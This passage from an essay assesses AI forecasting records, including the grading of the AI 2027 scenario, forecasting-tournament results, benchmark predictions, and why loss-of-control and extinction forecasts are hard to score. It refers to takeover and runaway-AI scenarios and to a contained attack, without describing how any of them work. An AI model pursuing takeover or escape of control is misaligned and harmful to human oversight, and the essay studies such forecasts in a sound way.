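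He warned that the bet had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had been investing in automated theorem proving. The result is therefore decent evidence that Christiano was overconfident about mathematics, but only weak evidence about the risk of runaway AI research.

### The grading of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how AI might take over coding and then become superintelligent during 2027. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that vaguer statements are more likely to come true. If a scenario has ten independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%.

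The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares progress on each measure with what the AI 2027 scenario predicted, and estimates that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. It rates most of the qualitative predictions as on schedule, including the prediction that coding agents would be useful but unreliable.

Individual results varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. METR's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical trajectory from the forecasting group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the forecasting group had originally published, which contained an error.

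The overall grade also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about compute, so the group averaged within categories first, which gave 58–66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project repeated the exercise and got 70–90%, with 75% as its working figure. It had also changed its method, dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had included the poor SWE-bench result, and the late-2025 compute predictions. The new figure therefore does not show that AI had begun to catch up with the scenario. The group reported that the scenario's biggest numerical error was in how much the public would care about AI, and that China had apparently not merged its AI projects, which it does by mid-2026 in the scenario.

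The forecasters graded their own work, so they have an interest in the result, but they published their calculations and listed their failures. The more serious limitation is that the grades cover only the period before AI takes over coding, which would happen in mid-2027 at 75% of the predicted pace and in early 2028 at 60%. The scenario could be right about everything up to that point and still be wrong about the explosion in capability that it predicts afterwards.

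### Forecasts that were too slow

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of experts and superforecasters about the best score AI would achieve on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

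The apparent five years of progress in a few weeks may be overstated, because the benchmark's problems change over time and the institute warns that scores on later sets may be lower. A reader also pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while a score of 14% would mean solving about two. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time. If ten such models independently tried sets of this size, the chance of at least one solving five or more would be about 40%. The forecast was still too low, because the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher, but the result is weaker evidence about ability than the two percentages suggest.

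The 2022 tournament provides better evidence because it covered several larger benchmarks. Of its 172 questions, 38 had resolved by the time the institute reported. Across three benchmarks and the mathematics olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The same people were too optimistic about clean energy technology, so they were not just sceptical of technology in general. For example, they expected machines to capture at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

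*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier test with similar results, in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked predictions of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Experts and superforecasters both guessed too low. By the second year the experts had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

A single wrong assumption can throw off a long-range forecast. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on Cotra's forecast, which came close on spending and the price of compute but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year. The actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at the first rate and 243-fold at the second.

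Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasts for that year had overshot, although it did not conclude that forecasters as a group should change their views much as a result. In one survey, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the best model got 81%. The same respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

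Some individuals were much too optimistic about how fast AI would progress. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem (one of a few famous open questions in mathematics) during 2025, but none did. It also lists Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then, and rates it mostly false.

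The forecast date for "weakly general AI" on Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from volunteers, moved later over roughly the same period in which models beat the expert panel's coding forecast. These are compatible because a high programming score does not settle the Metaculus question, which requires one system to pass several quite different tests, including a conversation test and an old video game. The date can also move later without any sign of slower progress. If forecasters think the event is equally likely to happen in any given year, provided it has not happened already, each year without it moves their median date one year later.

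### Sorting the cases

| Judgement | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Press, 2017: Facebook's chatbots were getting out of hand | The researchers changed an experiment | False alarm |
| OpenAI, 2019: people might misuse GPT-2 | No strong evidence of misuse by November 2019, but criminals misused later models | False alarm about GPT-2, partial hit about its successors |
| Enthusiasts, 2023: Auto-GPT was a step towards AGI | It failed at most complicated tasks, but its design worked with stronger models | False alarm in the short term, undecided about AGI |
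| Kokotajlo, 2021: what AI would look like by 2026 | Mostly right, with some errors of timing | Hit |
| Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2022: 8% and 16% for olympiad gold | Gold in July 2025 | Miss for both, smaller for Yudkowsky |
| Tournament, 2022: low probabilities for high benchmark scores | Models reached the scores | Miss |
| *AI 2027*: the events of 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace | Partial hit, too fast |
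| *AI 2027*: an explosion during 2027 | The deadline has not passed | Undecided |
| Expert panel, 2025: 14% on a coding benchmark in 2026 | A model scored 33% | Miss |
| One forecaster: 60% for a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 | No solution from the models in question | False alarm |

People who raised false alarms about prototypes expected weak systems to have large effects almost immediately. The misses came mostly from people who were asked to forecast a figure a few years ahead and predicted too little improvement. A forecaster could easily make both mistakes about the same system, by overrating what Auto-GPT could do in 2023 and underrating what systems with its design would do three years later.

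Simply extending the existing trend would have avoided some of these errors. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that did this, and the median of their forecasts was not clearly better either. But many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which suits such an algorithm. It also would not help predict a real discontinuity.

### What limits the record

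We can't calculate a rate of false alarms from this table, because people remember these cases for being striking, and nobody has a list of the prototypes that attracted no attention and led to nothing. People are also more likely to remember successful forecasts. If a thousand people published detailed forecasts and each had a 1% chance of being mostly right by luck, about ten would seem to have foreseen events. The accuracy of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay was probably more than luck, but its reputation alone can't establish that.

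Hindsight also makes prototypes look more informative than they were. Yudkowsky predicted in 2021 that however suddenly AI took off, people would be able to look back and find earlier systems that had "presaged the final system". Auto-GPT looks like a clear precursor now partly because agents succeeded. A fair test would require a written record, made before the outcome was known, of which prototypes would matter.

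Many claims are too vague to score even when people register them in advance. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that nothing "particularly scary" will happen by the end of 2027, beyond the hype of 2025, and that AI will still not be meaningfully self-improving. Someone could argue that the Hugging Face attack refutes the first prediction, and someone else could reply that the attack was contained and therefore not scary enough. More precise claims can also be hard to score. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) discusses its author's prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The author decided in the summer that the prediction had failed, but then checked and found the case ambiguous.

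Wording can change what a published probability means. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that its average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) points out that the survey had instead asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", would have given the same answer.

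Warnings are harder to score than ordinary predictions because people act on them. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of causing serious harm, and a warning leads its developer to take precautions that cut the chance to 3%. No harm will then occur 97% of the time, and the correct warning will usually look like a false alarm. GPT-2 is a slightly easier case because OpenAI eventually released the full model and no wave of misuse followed. A controlled comparison, such as the biology trial that gave only some of its novices access to AI, is better still.

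Forecasters can also state what they expect if nobody intervenes. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. This condition makes the forecasts clearer, but they are harder to check because AI companies have since paused or delayed some of their training. If coding is fully automated later than forecast, the group could fairly say that its condition was not met, and nobody will know exactly how much of the delay the pauses caused.

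Anyone looking back at warnings of human extinction from AI will find that it hasn't happened, however high the risk was, because nobody would be left to look back if it had. For disasters that people would survive, a year without one is very weak evidence that the risk is low. If Christiano puts the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within a year at 4% and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%, a year without one is 96% likely on Christiano's view and 99.9% likely on the sceptic's. That is a likelihood ratio of only 1.04 in the sceptic's favour. If both risks stayed constant, it would take about 58 such years for the ratio to reach 10.

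### Capability forecasts and runaway-risk forecasts

Capability forecasts have been tested much better than forecasts of runaway growth or loss of control. Forecasters can check a benchmark prediction against a score within a year or two, and they have now made enough of these predictions to reveal consistent errors. No forecast of an intelligence explosion has yet been resolved, and both sides can interpret the incidents relevant to loss of control in their own favour. A reader of the *AI 2027* grading similarly complained that nobody can grade its safety claim that a model "was aligned" until something goes wrong.

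In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The superforecasters predicted AI benchmarks poorly and the experts did better, but given those correlations, this is not a reason to adopt the experts' higher estimates of extinction risk or a strong reason to reject the superforecasters' lower ones. *The Extinction Tournament* reports that months of discussion and prizes for accuracy did not make the two groups' estimates converge on most of the risks.

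Instead of waiting to see which forecasts came true, the organisers asked participants to predict one another's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that those who did this best gave lower estimates of extinction risk from all causes by 2100. Among superforecasters, the best fifth put it at 0.4% and the worst fifth at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. This may be because people who understand their opponents' arguments end up less worried, or because people with unusual opinions overestimate how many others share them. Knowing what a group believes is also different from knowing whether it is right.

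Testing runaway-risk forecasts better would require predictions about what happens before a catastrophe, such as how much each new model speeds up research. METR's 2025 question about whether the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029 is one example. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.
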